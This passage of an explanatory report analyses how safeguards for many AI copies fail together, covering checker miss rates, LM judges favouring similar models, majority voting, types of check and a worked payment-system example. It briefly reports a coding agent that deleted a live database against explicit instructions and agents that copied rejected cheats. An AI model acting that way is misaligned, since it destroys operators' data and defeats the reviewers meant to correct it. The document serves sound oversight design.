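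| Safeguards | All fail if independent | All fail if 1% of failures are shared | All fail if 5% of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.020% | 0.059% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.010% | 0.050% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.010% | 0.050% |

When 5% of failures are shared, a third safeguard helps only a little and a fourth hardly at all. The operator would do better to look for the shared cause, since halving its probability would halve the total probability of failure.

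For three safeguards that each fail 1% of the time to fail together only once in a million trials, the shared cause could account for at most one in 10,000 of each safeguard's failures. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take about 30,000 failures of one safeguard without a joint failure, or three million trials at a 1% failure rate. Someone who multiplies three test results to get one in a million is therefore relying almost entirely on the assumption that the safeguards fail independently.

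### Miss rates on the copies' own failures

The important number for a checker is the fraction of the copies' actual failures that it misses. Suppose each copy fails a task with probability p = 10^−3. If the checker misses 1% of those failures, 10^−5 of all tasks end in an undetected failure. If it misses 30%, the figure is 3 × 10^−4. In either case, the checker could have a 1% miss rate on a general test.

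Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a proposal for deciding how much autonomy to give AI in software security, sets out the arithmetic. As before, q(x) is the chance that a copy fails on input x. Let m(x) be the chance that the checker misses that failure. If the two are independent once x is fixed, the chance that a failure escapes is

(average of q)(average of m) + Cov(q, m).

This is Littlewood and Miller's formula for two programs, with the checker in place of the second program.

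Suppose 1% of tasks confuse both a copy and its checker. The copy fails on 5% of the confusing tasks and 0.05% of the rest. The checker misses 60% of failures on confusing tasks and 0.4% on the rest. If a tester plants errors evenly across all tasks, the checker misses 1% of them. But half of the copy's own failures are on the confusing tasks, so the checker misses 30% of them. Ghanem suggests reporting the ratio of the two miss rates, which is 30 here and would be 1 for an independent checker.

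To measure the 30%, an operator needs to find failures by some means other than the checker. An operator who learns of failures only when the checker flags them will calculate a miss rate of zero. Customer complaints, later losses and full audits of randomly chosen approved work can all reveal missed failures, though complaints over-represent the failures that customers notice.

Showing that a check has a low miss rate also takes a long time. To put an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate, the check must catch about 300 of the copies' own failures without missing any. At a p of 10^−3, the copies take about 300,000 tasks to produce that many failures. If most of the 300 come from the same few faults, they are much weaker evidence.

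### Language models as judges

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models are more lenient towards models like themselves. They used 8,707 difficult questions, each with and without a list of possible answers. They measured how similar each pair of models was from their multiple-choice answers. Nine models then judged whether 39 models' free-form answers were right, without seeing the correct answers.

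The similarity measure adjusts for accuracy, because two accurate models often agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. It is (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected from two independent models with the same accuracies. Two different wrong answers count as disagreement, and the measure also uses the probability each model gave to each option.

All nine judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Part of this correlation arises because accurate models deserve higher scores and also resemble the better judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlations were still between 0.35 and 0.65.

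In one example, Qwen2.5-72B acted as judge and marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Llama had done better on the multiple-choice version, with 51% correct to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%. If the two models were no more accurate without the options, the judge must have accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and a third of Llama's. Both miss rates are far too high for a safeguard.

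Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found, as Kim and colleagues did, that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, an AI reviewer may therefore miss fewer errors in total but a larger share of the errors that copies still make. The study found a correlation between similarity and leniency but did not show that one causes the other. It tested models from early 2025 or before and measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

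### When several models vote

A majority vote lets each model check the others. The hazard-statement study by Tunctürk and colleagues shows the benefits and limits of this method. Three models each read every chemical's page ten times, and the vote kept the hazard statements that a majority reported. The table gives the results for the seven chemicals with several statements.

| System | Failures | Runs |
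|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 70 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 7 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 | 70 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 70 |

The vote corrected 36 of the 37 individual failures, so it protected well against the weakest model, but it did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. An operator who could identify the best model in advance would have gained nothing by adding the other two. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend comparing any vote with the best single model, not the average one.

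The one failure of the vote came from the rule for combining answers. A server error had removed Gemini's answer, and the two remaining models then had to agree. One of them omitted a statement, so the vote dropped it. Tunctürk and colleagues treat the voter as a component that can fail like any other. If it fails with probability v, and at least two models fail with probability F, the whole system fails with probability

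v + (1 − v)F.

This can never be less than v, however good the models are. With a v of 5%, the estimate for the system was 8.3% to 10.8%, compared with 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini alone, so the vote lost most of its advantage over even Gemini, the middle model.

These results demonstrate a method but are weak evidence of how good the three models are. The researchers chose the nine chemicals for convenience, and the models may have known some of the answers from training. All of Gemini's failures were on one chemical and all of Qwen's were on three others. With seven chemicals, there would be a 4-in-7 chance of no overlap if the two models' weaknesses were unrelated, so the lack of overlap is weak evidence about whether they fail independently. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted chemicals instead of runs, the estimates for the vote and the best model overlapped.

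*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested voting among programs written by twelve language models for 224 programming problems. Letting five programs vote raised the average share of problems solved without error from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the possible improvement.

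In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), coding agents repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the same anti-missile specification. The agents ran on 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Their 48 accepted programs produced 429 shared failures in a million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs.

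Taking a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures each. Voting can't correct a mistake that most of the voting programs share, and many of these programs made the same geometry mistake. They drew a circle through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them, which is not always the same circle.

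### What each kind of check shares with the copies

An operator can add a different kind of check instead of more models. The table builds on Ghanem's comparison of what AI systems and their checkers may have in common.

| Check | What it shares with the copies | What it is best at | How it can fail along with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy | Weights, and usually prompt and tools | Slips that vary from run to run | Any fault in the weights or prompt |
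| A different model family | Much public training text, and often the same evidence | Faults peculiar to one family | Inputs that are hard for all models, or false evidence |
| A person | The specification and the evidence | Instructions or results that make no sense | Trust in a usually reliable system, or too many cases at once |
| Ordinary software tests | The specification and reference data | Breaches of a written rule | A missing or mistaken rule, or wrong data |
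| A formal proof checker | The formal statement and its assumptions | Invalid steps in a proof | A valid proof of the wrong statement |
| Fixed permissions and spending limits | Perhaps the same accounts and settings | Capping the harm, whatever the cause | Limits that are too loose, or that a copy or an update can change |

A second copy of the same agent is the easiest check to add, but the weakest, especially if it reads the first copy's reasoning, because it may then accept the same false step.

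A person has a different history from a model, but the operator can lose that advantage by showing the reviewer the copy's answer first, because the reviewer may adopt its assumptions. Ghanem cites an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one and were more confident that it was secure. Reviewers who form their own judgement before seeing the copy's are less likely to rely on it too much. The same precaution applies to AI reviewers. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents may conform if they can see each other's votes.

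Human reviewers also become less reliable when many copies fail together. Suppose reviewers can examine 400 cases a day and normally receive 300. If a common cause sends them 4,000, they have to hurry, so they miss a larger share of the errors when there are more errors to find. The safest rule is for unexamined work to wait. If the software instead approves anything that nobody has examined within an hour, an overload lets cases through unchecked.

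Ordinary tests do not depend on a model's judgment of what looks plausible. A program that checks an invoice's arithmetic gives the same result however persuasive the invoice is. But a test covers only what someone thought to include. All 48 programs in the experiment by Ron and colleagues had passed 200 random tests, yet 21 failed later. A program that fails 419 times in a million, as often as the worst groups of three did, has a 92% chance of passing 200 such tests. And if a copy writes both the program and its tests, a misunderstanding of the task will appear in both.

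A formal proof checker goes further because it verifies every step of a proof, regardless of who or what wrote it. Its guarantee covers only the formal statement. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel proved to meet its specification, though the proof depends on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the startup code. For most of what agents do, such as answering a customer or choosing a supplier, nobody has a formal statement to prove.

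Permissions and spending limits restrict actions without assessing whether they are right. Ghanem describes a 2025 case in which a coding agent deleted a live database despite an explicit instruction not to change anything. An instruction works only if the model follows it, but if the agent's account had lacked permission to delete the database, the deletion would have failed whatever the model decided. The company responded by separating test data from live data automatically and improving its ability to undo changes.

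All of these checks except the limits depend on a correct specification of the task. Ambiguous wording caused some of the failures in Ron and colleagues' experiment. The specification didn't say how to compare two nearly equal angles, and programs that compared them differently from the reference program counted as wrong. Ghanem concludes that the people a system is meant to serve have to decide what it should do, because every automatic check compares the system's behaviour with a requirement that came from outside the check.

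### A payment system from start to finish

Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies that each pay ten suppliers' invoices a day, for a total of 100,000 payments averaging $2,000 each. The copies get one payment in 1,000 wrong, or 100 a day. As in the earlier payment example, staff can repair 20 wrong payments a day, so the company sets its limit at an average of ten wrong payments a day. It also accepts at most a one-in-1,000 chance per year of losing more than $5 million in a day. These figures are invented.

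Every payment goes through two checks. A model from another family reads the invoice, and an ordinary program compares the payment with the purchase order and the company's register of suppliers. If either check finds a problem, the payment is held until a person reviews it.

To find out how the two checks fail together, the company collects 1,000 of the copies' own mistakes, including those that a check stopped and those the company found later by comparing its payments with suppliers' accounts. It then runs both checks on each mistake.

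| Mistake | Number | Model misses | Program misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread amount or account | 800 | 160 | 8 | 2 |
| Duplicate invoice with a new number | 150 | 75 | 60 | 30 |
| Forged change of bank details | 50 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 280 | 118 | 77 |

The model misses 28% of the mistakes and the program misses 11.8%. If these misses were independent, both would miss about 33 of the 1,000 mistakes, but both miss 77. The excess comes from forged bank details, which defeat both. The program compares the payment with the register, which already contains the forged details. For duplicates, the two miss about as many together as independence predicts.

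At 100 mistakes a day, 7.7 would get past both checks. The company considers adding a third model, but 5.6 a day would still get through if that model had the same miss rates as the first for each kind of mistake and missed independently within each kind. Instead, the company has staff telephone the supplier about every change of bank details, using the number in the original contract. If the calls miss one forgery in ten, the total drops to 3.7 a day. The call works better than the third model because it uses evidence the forger hasn't touched.

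Staff can also let wrong payments through. The two checks stop about 92 wrong payments a day, along with 300 correct ones. If staff mistakenly release 5% of the wrong ones, another 4.6 a day get through. That brings the total to 8.3 a day, which is within the limit of ten, and more than half of those are payments that a check had already stopped. The company also keeps rejected payments out of the copies' shared records, because Vaid's agents copied cheats even after a reviewer had rejected them.

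None of this protects against the largest loss. If a faulty update corrupted the register so that every payment went to a stranger's account, the company would lose $200 million in a day. The copies, the model and the program would not catch the error because they all read the same register, and nobody would telephone the suppliers because none had asked for a change.

The company therefore asks its bank to pay no more than $1 million a day in total to accounts the company has not paid before. The bank uses its own records, so the corrupted register doesn't affect the limit. New suppliers normally receive about $400,000 a day, well below the limit. The limit doesn't cover overpayments to existing suppliers, but the company can usually recover those.

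Suppose a disaster of this kind has a 1% chance of happening in a year, and there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the bank's limit isn't working. If the two are independent, the chance of both is one in 100,000. But if one such disaster in 50 begins with a change of banking software that also removes the limit, the risk rises to about 20 in 100,000. That still meets the target of one in 1,000, and the company can lower the risk further by having someone test the limit after every software change.

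If the company expands to 100,000 copies with the same repair staff, the copies will make 1,000 mistakes a day, and the company can let no more than 1% of them through, down from 8.3% now. Most of that improvement has to come from catching duplicates and deciding more carefully about stopped payments. Ordinary payments to new suppliers will rise to $4 million a day, so the company will have to raise the bank's cap to at least that amount or make new suppliers wait. A $4 million cap still keeps losses below $5 million, but after another tenfold expansion, the company could no longer pay all its new suppliers on time and stay within that limit.
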